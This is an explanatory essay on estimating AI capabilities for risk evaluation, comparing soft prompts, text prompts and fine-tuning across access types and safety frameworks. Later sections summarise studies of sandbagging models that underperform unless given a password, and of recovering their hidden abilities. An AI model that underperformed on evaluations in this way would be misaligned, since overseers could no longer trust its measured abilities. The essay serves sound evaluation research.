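If each of a million users independently has a one in 100,000 chance of finding text that elicits the ability, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. But if the text is a random three-token password from a 50,000-token vocabulary and each user makes 1,000 guesses, each user's chance is $8 \times 10^{-12}$, and the probability that anyone succeeds is 0.0008%.

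Users' attempts also aren't independent. If "convert this date" fails for one person, it will probably fail for everyone else who types it, so a million users may try only a few thousand different ideas. Most of them aren't looking for hidden abilities. An organised search can make up for having fewer people. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company's automated search had at least matched the combined findings of its outside testers in one kind of safety test. But users can keep searching with new methods after a pre-release evaluation has ended.

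Sharing is the strongest part of this argument, because people can use a text they couldn't have discovered themselves. But a text that spreads publicly also reaches the company, which can block it or retrain the model. A string that depends on one model's quirks may stop working at the next update, though a readable instruction will probably last longer.

The soft-prompt result is a good reason to search for text that elicits the same ability. How much the result should count depends on what that search finds, so neither view works as a general rule.

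### What current rules ask evaluators to match

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most explicit standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement will begin in August 2026.

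The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of missing abilities. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and changes to rate limits. Evaluators must at least match both the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to the risk and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model.

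If misusers can send only text, the evaluator has to search for text at least as well as they could. The appendix doesn't require the evaluator to assume that misusers can send vectors. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators better tools than these misusers have, including access to gradients and activations where appropriate. It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum period for most evaluations. That may be enough time to train a soft prompt and run a gradient search, but it is short compared with the time a service stays online.

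The companies' frameworks are less specific. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

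Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing models with computing power, supporting software and other aids suited to each threat. It also says evaluations should be conservative because other people may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk. This warning appears in a note on AI research but applies mainly to other risks, since the company doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into eliciting AI research abilities than it does itself.

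Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a specific standard for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed rules, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation, with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The July 2026 version instead requires regular risk reports that set out the threat models, the evidence about each model's abilities and the company's reasoning.

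None of these passages mentions soft prompts. The EU's standard and Anthropic's former one both start from what realistic misusers could do, which supports judging a text-only service mainly by what text prompts can elicit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind add the caution that users may eventually find better text prompts than evaluators did.

### How much to count after each kind of search

The grades below apply only to a soft prompt that has passed the controls for teaching.

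| Result of the search | Best text in the calendar example | How far the ability counts | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text equivalent found | 78% | In full | The text's score and how the evaluator found it |
| Partly recovered | 50% | Up to the text's score, with higher scores not ruled out | Both scores, the baseline and the recovered share |
| Serious search failed | 36% | At the text's score, with an estimated chance that users could do better | Methods, prompt lengths, budget and results on known texts |
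| No search made | 35%, from the handwritten prompts | Undecided, but provisionally in full if misuse could cause severe harm | That nobody has searched |

Once an evaluator finds a typed text that scores 78% on new dates, the soft prompt hardly matters for assessing text-only users. How the evaluator found the text still matters. If a person wrote it, or a gradient-free search found it within a few thousand requests, ordinary users could find it too. If it is a string of word fragments from a gradient search, it shows only that the ability is reachable by text. If misuse would be serious, the evaluator should still count the ability in full, because the string could leak or someone could find a similar one using an open-weight model. In that case, the evaluator should publish the score and withhold the string.

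Suppose a text prompt recovers only part of the ability, scoring 50% where the soft prompt scores 80%. Whether the missing 30 points matter depends on the level at which the ability becomes a concern. If that level is 40%, the text prompt has already passed it. If it is 70%, nobody has shown that users can reach it, but a longer prompt or a better search might. The evaluator should then check the questions that only the soft prompt gets right. If the text prompt fails on ordinary conversions there, and not just on details such as the answer format, the evaluator should report that users might reach 70%.

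**Serious search failed.** A serious search covers plain requests, handwritten prompts, token search from many starting points, descriptions of the vectors, and long prompts with worked examples. The evaluator also needs to know how often the same search succeeds when a good text is known to exist. Suppose the evaluator initially gives a 50% chance that users could find a calendar text, and the search finds 90% of known texts on comparable tasks. After a failed search, the chance falls to

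$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If the search finds only 20% of the known texts, the chance is still 44%. The initial 50% is a guess, and so is the assumption that a calendar text would be as easy to find as the known ones. The known texts are probably easier to find because people have already thought of them, so the true chance after a failed search is probably higher than 9%. For a harder test, a colleague could lock a different ability behind an unusual but meaningful phrase and have the evaluator search for the phrase.

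A 9% chance is negligible for calendar conversion but might justify extra safeguards for an ability that could cause severe harm. In either case, the evaluator shouldn't report that text can't bring out the ability, and should repeat the search when the model changes or a much better search method appears.

Two hundred handwritten prompts are only the start of a serious search. If the company has to decide about a release before anyone can search further, the decision should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. For calendar conversion, it can use the 35% figure and correct it later. For an ability that could cause severe harm, it should assume that users can reach the soft prompt's 80% until someone has searched seriously. OpenAI does something similar when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

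## Judging the risk when users have the weights or a richer interface

Anyone who can download a model can load the 20 vectors directly, so it doesn't matter whether text can also bring out the calendar ability. At 16 bits per number, the vectors fit in a file of about 160 kilobytes. The object-detection prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* took up 17.6 to 49.6 kilobytes, compared with 666 megabytes for the LoRA file that matched their accuracy. Those prompts lost most of their benefit on a newer model, so an update to a hosted model could make a soft prompt useless. A soft prompt keeps working on a downloaded copy because the copy doesn't change.

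The concern extends to harmful abilities. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts to recover information that earlier training had supposedly deleted from open models.

### A floor on what the weights allow

A person who can train a soft prompt on an open-weight model can usually fine-tune the model as well, because both methods need gradients and examples, and their memory requirements overlap. In the object-detection study, training a soft prompt on four images at a time took about as much memory as training a small LoRA on one. This person can choose whichever method works better, so they can reach at least the soft prompt's 80%, and fine-tuning may achieve more.

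The difference between soft prompts and LoRA depends on the task. Across the study's 20 image domains, soft prompts and the best LoRA both averaged 14.2. But LoRA led 20.2 to 9.0 on aerial photographs, while soft prompts led 13.8 to 9.6 on sports.

The researchers also tested a model that controls a robot in a simulated kitchen, with 60 trials per method. It opened a drawer in 30% of trials unaided, 45% with the best soft prompt and 78% after LoRA training. This soft prompt also fed vectors to the part of the model that produces the robot's movements. At turning on a tap, the model succeeded in 32% of trials with the soft prompt and 27% with the same LoRA, a difference of three trials. An evaluator who tested only soft prompts on the drawer task would have underestimated the model's success rate by 33 percentage points.

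Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. The LoRA that matched the soft prompts lowered the model's score on general questions about pictures by 35%. This is a problem for a company that wants one model for everything, but someone misusing the model can keep the original alongside the tuned copy.

The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it also matters less here, because users with the weights can teach the model too. Even a soft prompt that failed the earlier controls shows what the model can do after training on those examples. The evaluator should then ask who else could get the examples. If ordinary users have no source of correct date conversions, the evaluator's training set gave the model information they couldn't, but they wouldn't need the examples if someone shared the finished soft prompt.

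### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure how capable a determined misuser could make the model by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the misuser was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

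The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, which helped them tell refusals apart from a lack of ability. Other versions were also trained on tasks in one of the two fields, using a web browser or a computer terminal. The researchers compared the results with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

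In biology, the training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The gain on the hardest contest problems was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none of these extra methods added more than four points.

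According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High even after this fine-tuning. Wallace et al. conclude in the 2026 conference version that the release caused limited new harm.

The study may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do, because its training sets were fairly small and its tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues also note that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more than reinforcement learning did. But the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared it with.

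METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. OpenAI didn't publish the scores at which it would rate a model High, so outsiders can't tell how close the tuned model came. METR also points out that the threat model doesn't cover the possibility of a well-funded company retraining the model for its own purposes and releasing the new weights, which would give everyone else a stronger starting point.

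Evaluators also have to decide what to compare an open model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing it with the tools and models people already have, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Suppose a new open model gets 80% of dates right with the soft prompt, but an older one gets 85% from a plain question. Releasing the new model then adds little risk from this ability.

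But if each of ten releases improves on the last by two points, the ability rises by 20 points without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

### How capable open-weight models are now

The gpt-oss results don't carry over to the best open-weight models of late 2026, which are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

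The gap varies with the task. In results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi scored 77.9 on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 75.2. But on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable scored 70.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

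If these gaps persist, an ability that only the best closed models have in December 2026 could appear in a downloadable model by mid-2027. A company that limits its users to text may delay access to an ability by only a few months. The comparisons use models as released, so someone who fine-tunes an open model for one task may already have closed part of the gap.

### Servers that accept vectors

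Some services let users send input vectors without giving them the weights. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on a server, supports this. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, once the operator sets `--enable-prompt-embeds`, users can send vectors in place of text or mixed with it. Earlier documentation described this only for plain text completion, but the current version also describes it for chat messages, where vectors can go before or after any piece of text.

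The option is off by default, as NVIDIA states in its documentation for software that runs vLLM. Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* describes the default as a fix for a flaw that let attackers disable a server with malformed vectors, so the reason for it has nothing to do with hidden abilities. vLLM still warns operators to enable the option only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program.

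Operators may have ordinary reasons to turn on prompt-embedding input. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the example of a document-search system that has already converted its results into vectors. NVIDIA's version accepts up to 10 megabytes per request, enough for about 1,200 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, so the calendar prompt would easily fit.

Users of such a server can send vectors as well as text, so the evaluator should count the soft prompt's 80% in full. Users still can't get gradients from the server. If the model is open-weight, they can train the vectors on their own copy and use the server for its computing power. If the weights are private, they would need a slower search without gradients, or a copy of the evaluator's file. The evaluator should therefore store a soft prompt for a dangerous ability as carefully as the ability warrants. The evaluator should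 also ask the operator how the server is configured, since the chat page most customers see may not show that another interface accepts vectors.

### Tuning services

A hosted tuning service lets customers upload examples, then fine-tunes a copy of the model and runs it for them. The customers send only text, but the text changes the weights, so a search for text prompts can't establish what these customers can get the model to do.

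*A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that someone with released weights chooses the training data, learning rate and number of updates, whereas a tuning service can control the training itself. The service could reject certain examples, limit training steps or test the tuned model before the customer gets it. Limiting the number of examples might not help much, since Greenblatt and colleagues often restored most of a password-locked ability with a single good example.

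The evaluator should count the ability in full unless the provider can show that its limits work. The most direct test is to upload the calendar examples through the service as a customer would, then score the tuned model on dates from other centuries. If it scores 90%, that score matters more than the 80% reached with the soft prompt.

Some servers let customers supply an already trained LoRA instead. vLLM's *Security* says that loading one while the server is running is off by default and that operators shouldn't offer it to untrusted users. Where this is allowed, anyone with a suitable LoRA file can change the model's behavior, so the evaluator also needs a fine-tuning result.

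### Images and audio

Many chat services accept pictures. An encoder $g$ turns a picture $x$ into a series of vectors $g(x)$, which enter the model alongside the token embeddings. A user can change these vectors slightly by changing the picture slightly, which isn't possible with text. But the user can only supply vectors that the encoder produces from some picture.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can hold nearly as much data as the calendar soft prompt. It has 150,528 brightness values, which take up about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each. Five seconds of uncompressed speech take up about the same. However, encoders discard much of the detail in a picture, and services may shrink or compress it first. There may be no picture that produces vectors close to the calendar prompt.

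The object-detection study gives some evidence that soft prompts can resemble the vectors a model receives from pictures. When the researchers removed an object's name from the question, the trained vectors ended up closest to image vectors from pictures of that object. They were in effect a visual substitute for the missing name, which a user could simply type. When the question included the name, the trained vectors did not resemble pictures of the object.

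Image and audio inputs give users more options than text alone, but don't necessarily let them send the soft prompt. The evaluator should extend the search to scanned pages, photographs, recordings and images found with the model's gradients. The ability then counts as reachable at least up to the best score from any of these inputs or from text. As with text, ordinary users may be unable to find an image that the evaluator needed a gradient search to find.

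The evaluator should also check whether the server accepts image or audio vectors directly. vLLM's security page lists both among the inputs that clients may supply. A user who can send these vectors doesn't need to find a picture or recording that produces them.

### Stolen weights and later release

A risk judgement made for a text-only service no longer holds once users gain another kind of access. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, few people could use it outside Meta's own products. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day, describes software for fine-tuning the model. Any assessment of Muse Spark 1.2 that assumed text-only access would have needed replacing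 before that date.

The new assessment has to come before release because a company can't take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that copies can spread quickly and irreversibly. On a hosted service, the company can block a newly discovered prompt or withdraw the model, but neither step affects copies on other people's computers. A company that might later release a model's weights should keep its soft-prompt results and fine-tune the model before deciding whether to release them, even if the ability didn't count when it assessed the hosted service.

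Thieves can do everything with stolen weights that users can do with open ones, though fewer people may have the model. The company may not know about a theft, so it has to estimate in advance how likely one is and what the thieves could do. If it counts only what text can elicit, it is relying on its security to keep thieves from eliciting the rest. Meta's safety report on the hosted Muse Spark covers weight security alongside the model's risk evaluations, which makes it easier to consider the two together.

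The table shows how much weight to give an ability that has appeared only with a soft prompt. If users have several kinds of access, the evaluator should assess each one and use the highest resulting level.

| Access | What users can do | How far the ability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Search for a text prompt | According to the result of the text search |
| Text with images or audio | Also influence the input vectors through an encoder | At least up to the best text, image or recording found |
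| Server that accepts vectors | Load a trained soft prompt | In full |
| Hosted tuning | Change the weights within the provider's limits | In full, unless tests show that the limits prevent it |
| Open weights | Load soft prompts and fine-tune freely | In full, as a floor |
| Stolen weights | The same, but only for those who obtain a copy | In full for them, weighted by the chance of theft |

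## Using soft-prompt scores as an upper bound

Although a high soft-prompt score is a reason to worry, an evaluator might find a low one reassuring and treat it as an upper bound on what text can do. If 20 trained vectors had got only 25% of the calendar dates right, for example, the evaluator might have decided that nobody could do much better by typing, and skipped the search for text. The theorem behind this idea concerns the best possible soft prompt, which training may not have found.

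### What the theorem covers

Because every text prompt is also a soft prompt, the best soft prompt does at least as well as the best text of the same length in the same position. But training produces one particular soft prompt, $\hat{P}$, which may fall short of the best one by some amount $\delta$. If $s(P)$ is the share of test dates the model gets right with prompt $P$, and $T_L$ is again the set of text prompts of length $L$, the evaluator knows only that

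$$\max_{P \in T_L} s(P) \;\le\; s(\hat{P}) + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the calendar prompt's 80% is an upper bound for 20-token texts in that position. If $\delta$ is 15 points, some text might reach 95%. Nobody can measure $\delta$ directly, but a single text can set a lower bound on it. For example, a 20-token text that scores 88% in that position proves that $\delta$ is at least 8 points.

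The evaluator can ensure that the soft prompt scores at least as high as the best known text of the same length. They start one training run from that text's embeddings, score the prompt before and during training, and keep the best version. This guarantee covers only the examples used to choose that version, and a text nobody has thought of could still score higher.

### How the bound fails in practice

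Soft-prompt training often misses better vectors. When Nordby trained 16 vectors to make a small model repeat a string, the loss was 0.557 for a nine-token string but 1.40 for a five-token one, which should be no harder to repeat. Nordby attributes the difference to unstable training and thinks that better settings and more compute would probably have removed it. In another task, a model did worse with 64 vectors than with 16 (a loss of 8.31 against 7.56). Text can outperform a poorly trained soft prompt, as it did in Deng and colleagues' experiments with 16 training examples per class.

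The theorem also leaves out longer texts, such as a prompt full of worked examples. An evaluator can cover these with longer soft prompts, but those usually take longer to train, so $\delta$ may grow. The ceiling doesn't strictly cover shorter texts either, such as those with ten tokens, though padding them with spaces would probably change little.

A user can also change the question itself, while the soft prompt is only added to a fixed question. For example, the user could first ask how many days apart the two calendars were in 1850, then ask the model in a second message to add that number to the date. If the model gets the first step right 92% of the time and the second 95%, the user gets the right date about 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the soft prompt. With a tool that runs code, the model might make almost no mistakes. To cover these cases, the evaluator has to test the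 soft prompt in the same kind of conversation and with the same tools.

Finally, training minimises a loss, so it can settle on a soft prompt that gets fewer answers right than a text would. Suppose a text gives the right date a probability of 0.6 every time. The model's top choice is then always right, and the average loss is 0.51. A soft prompt gives the right date a probability of 0.99 on 80% of questions, but only 0.3 on the others, where a wrong date comes first. Its average loss is 0.25, so training favours the soft prompt even though it gets only 80% right. Choosing among saved versions of the soft prompt by accuracy helps, but only if training has produced an accurate one along the way.

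### Fine-tuning as a ceiling for text

The theorem doesn't settle the practical question, so evaluators need experiments that show how often a trained intervention outperforms the best text. Che, Casper and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget a dual-use area of biology and saved eight versions from each method. Adding one existing model brought the total to 65.

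They then tried 11 ways to recover the lost test score and measured how much each one brought back. Five changed only the text, and six changed the input embeddings, the internal values or the weights. Each method had to find a single input or change that worked for every question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing particular answers.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best text method. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a text method that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning was therefore the conservative method, because it usually overestimated what text could recover. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has the direction reversed and describes fine-tuning as overestimating the models' robustness.)

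Four other methods helped predict the best text method's results: changing the input embeddings, changing the internal values, removing unimportant weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Their results all correlated positively with those of the best text method, though the text methods correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Three other text methods explained about 77% of the variation in the best text result, and allowing methods that change the model among the three raised this to about 82%. The researchers think the benefit could be greater for a truly new text method, because the ones they tested were so alike.

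A correlation doesn't establish an upper bound, though. If changing the embeddings always recovered half as much as the best text, the correlation would be perfect, but the embedding result would never be an upper bound. The embedding method was the closest of the six to a soft prompt, but the researchers limited how far its vectors could move from a fixed text. They call fine-tuning conservative, but don't say the same of the embedding method. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about soft-prompt scores.

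The figure of 64 out of 65 also doesn't imply a 98% chance of the same result on the next model, because all the models came from the same original and many were successive versions from one training run. On the original model, which had forgotten nothing, the best text method scored higher instead. The model scored 70% unaided, 75% with that method and 71% with the best change to its embeddings, internal values or weights. This is a small difference on one model, but it resembles the calendar case, where nobody trained the model to hide or forget anything.

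Results also transferred poorly to the institute's own test of similar knowledge, so an evaluator needs a separate upper bound for each task. In a smaller, nine-model experiment on safeguards, fine-tuning tested in single exchanges didn't usually outperform a method that used whole conversations.

### Models that hide an ability

Prompting is least reliable when a model has learned to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether testers could recognise such models. One team produced five models, two of which did badly on some tasks unless the input contained a password. A second team, which didn't know the passwords, had to identify those two.

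The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar, one of the underperforming models, improved less with these prompts than some models that weren't underperforming. But when the team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from a task, it scored higher on that task than it had with the password.

The other underperforming model, Oak, held back only on computer-security puzzles. Its password was two-space indentation, instead of four-space, in the description of its tools, which raised its score by 13 points. The testers' prompts raised it by 8 points, and fine-tuning on one correct solution raised it by about 35. Fine-tuning therefore gained about 22 points more than the password, the only text known to unlock Oak. Some other text might do better than the password, so fine-tuning could have overestimated the effect of text here by at most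 about 22 points.

Part of such a gap can arise because training teaches the model the task. Fine-tuning on one winning game of noughts and crosses brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Honest models also gained about 10 points on some reasoning and science questions. The testers kept the stage of training that scored best on the evaluation itself, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they were.

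Taylor and colleagues also found that the training examples had to come from the task being tested. Fine-tuning Oak on other tasks did not improve its puzzle score. Similarly, an evaluator who trained the calendar soft prompt on arithmetic and saw no improvement on dates would have learned little about the model's ability to work with dates.

Taylor and colleagues cite a similar result from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by also training their internal activations to differ when the password was missing. Fine-tuning still brought out the hidden ability, but steering didn't.

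### When text beats training

A more recent study shows that training doesn't always outperform text prompting. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer badly and then tried to restore their normal performance. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The text method put five worked examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuning used four.

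| Model | Told to underperform | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% |

On the first three models, an evaluator who tried only worked examples would have missed much of the ability. On Qwen, an evaluator who used the fine-tuned score as a ceiling would have set the ceiling about 9 points too low. That score came from four training examples and had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. With 16 examples, the score rose to 73.8% and the variation nearly disappeared, so the low ceiling probably resulted from too little training data.

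The researchers also tested models from *The Elicitation Game*. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, prompting with five worked examples scored 57.8% and 51.4%, while full fine-tuning scored 28.2% and 17.8%. On one of the versions that Hofstätter and colleagues made harder to unlock, prompting with worked examples scored 26.8% and fine-tuning scored 58.4%. However, another method that changed only the input scored 60.8% on that version.

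Niyigaba and colleagues also measured which attention heads tend to be active together, and found that the links within groups of heads weakened when a model underperformed. They then trained small adjustments to only the heads that had lost the most links. On MMLU, this beat both kinds of fine-tuning on all the models, and the results varied much less between runs. On Qwen it reached 70.3%, still slightly below the score with worked examples.

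No single method can therefore serve as the upper bound. The evaluator should run several and take the highest of all the scores, including any from text prompts. The study's comparisons didn't include soft prompts, so it's unclear where they would have ranked.

### When a score limits the risk

An evaluator's test score is an upper bound on what users can achieve if the evaluator has at least as much skill, time and equipment as they do. Users are more numerous and have more time, but soft prompts partly make up for this by giving the evaluator a tool that text-only users lack.

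Second, the tested model can stand in for the same model in real use, where it might do better because some ordinary input happens to bring out the ability, or because it was holding back during the test. Training the model, or training a soft prompt for it, can deal with this if three things are true:

1. **The model underperforms on the training examples too.** Otherwise training has nothing to correct. Oak passed through training on other tasks with its hidden ability intact.
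2. **Underperforming raises the loss.** If people wrote the training answers and made mistakes that the model wouldn't make, training pushes the model towards their mistakes. This isn't a problem for calendar dates, which a program can compute, but it could be for tasks where the model is better than the people writing the answers.
3. **Training then removes the problem.** With four examples, fine-tuning sometimes failed to do this for Qwen. A soft prompt has a harder job than fine-tuning, because it has to work around whatever is holding the model back without changing the weights.

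The calendar soft prompt probably meets the first two conditions, since its training examples are ordinary date conversions with correct answers. It may or may not meet the third, depending on how well the training went.

### What it means when large soft prompts fail

Nordby is more optimistic about the third condition, arguing that the model's workings can't stay hidden from a soft prompt trained by gradient descent, because gradient descent also built the model. If so, a behaviour that even large soft prompts can't produce should be very hard for users to elicit with text.

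It is reasonable to forecast that text prompts will score no higher than a soft prompt, because most of the text searches described earlier recovered only part of a soft prompt's gain, even when they used gradients. This isn't guaranteed, because training can end in a poor result, as it did with Nordby's five-token string. Nordby also acknowledges that some settings train soft prompts better than others and that the result can depend on the path training takes.

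Soft prompts should give a tighter upper bound than fine-tuning on what text can elicit, because they act only through the input. Nordby points out that LoRA and similar methods change how the model works and may add abilities it didn't have.

Two teams could test the forecast. The first fine-tunes a model so that a harmless behaviour appears only after certain texts. The second, which doesn't know those texts, gets examples of the behaviour and tries to produce it with soft prompts of various lengths, training settings and starting points. If a text works and the soft prompts all fail, a low soft-prompt score is weak evidence that text can't elicit an ability. The evidence is stronger if the soft prompts succeed every time, but it is still limited, because fifty successes out of fifty would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and natural abilities may behave differently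 from planted ones. Password-locked models would suit this test, since the first team knows a text that works.

Nordby ran a related experiment on TinyLlama, a small model with an original version and a version trained for chat. The chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. Nordby trained soft prompts of 64 vectors to improve both versions at this task. The losses fell to 2.294 and 2.285, narrowing the gap by about 64%.

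The chat version with its soft prompt still produced dialogue far more often than the original did. The training text contained few dialogues, so this hardly affected the loss. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would have thought the soft prompt had nearly undone the chat training.

### The cost of too much caution

An upper bound can be correct but too high to be useful. Che and colleagues compare their approach to how engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load. The extra strength costs money, and an overly cautious upper bound has drawbacks too, such as needless restrictions on a useful model. If evaluators warn about many abilities that no user reaches, the company may also start to ignore their warnings.

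Their results show how large the excess can be. For each of the eight forgetting methods, they picked the version that best combined forgetting with general usefulness. These versions averaged 28% on the biology test. The best text method raised the average to 32%, and the best change to the model's embeddings, internal values or weights raised it to 61%. Seven of the eight models would have crossed a 50% limit after such a change, but none would have with text. The higher scores are the right basis for deciding whether to release the weights. Applying the same limit to them for a text-only service would mean restricting seven models because of scores that no tested text came close to.

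Better text methods may appear, so the text scores aren't a safe ceiling either. The evaluator should estimate how likely users are to cross the limit and weigh that against the harm they could do. If $p$ is the chance that users can cross it, $H$ the expected harm if they do and $C$ the cost of the restriction, an effective restriction is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > C$$

With a 15% chance, this means restricting the model if the harm would be more than about seven times as bad as the restriction. A soft-prompt score above the limit raises $p$, but not to 100%.

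### Scores on both sides of a limit

Suppose the calendar ability stands in for a dangerous one, and the company has decided to add safeguards once users can convert 70% of dates. The best text prompt found in a serious search scores 50%, the soft prompt scores 80%, and a fine-tuned model scores 90%.

| Way of using the model | Best score | Against a limit of 70% | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
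| Text | 50% | Below | Users can reach at least 50%, and may or may not be able to reach 70% |
| Soft prompt | 80% | Above | Anyone who can send vectors can cross the limit |
| Fine-tuning | 90% | Above | Anyone who can change the weights can cross the limit |

For a text-only service, the evaluator should also estimate the chance that users could find a text prompt that scores above 70%, so that the company can apply the rule above. If the company is also considering releasing the weights, the 90% soft-prompt score already shows that people could cross the limit.

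Now suppose the limit is 85%. The soft prompt scores below it, but the evaluator needs an estimate of $\delta$ to conclude that text would too. The evaluator could take 20 similar tasks for which a good text is known, train soft prompts for them with the same budget but without using those texts, and compare the scores. Suppose that on 19 of the tasks the soft prompt scores no more than 6 points below the known text. Adding 6 points to the calendar prompt's 80% gives 86%, which is over the limit, so the evaluator can't rule out a text that crosses it.

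If the soft prompts were never more than 2 points behind, the number of test dates would determine whether the ceiling falls below the 85% limit. With 200 dates, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and adding the 2 points puts the ceiling at around 87.5%. With 1,000 dates, the margin is about 2.5 points and the ceiling is 84.5%. The evaluator could then report that a text of the same length, in the same position, probably can't reach 85% in a single exchange. If the service offers longer prompts, conversations or tools, the evaluator has to repeat the measurements with those before making the same claim about its users.
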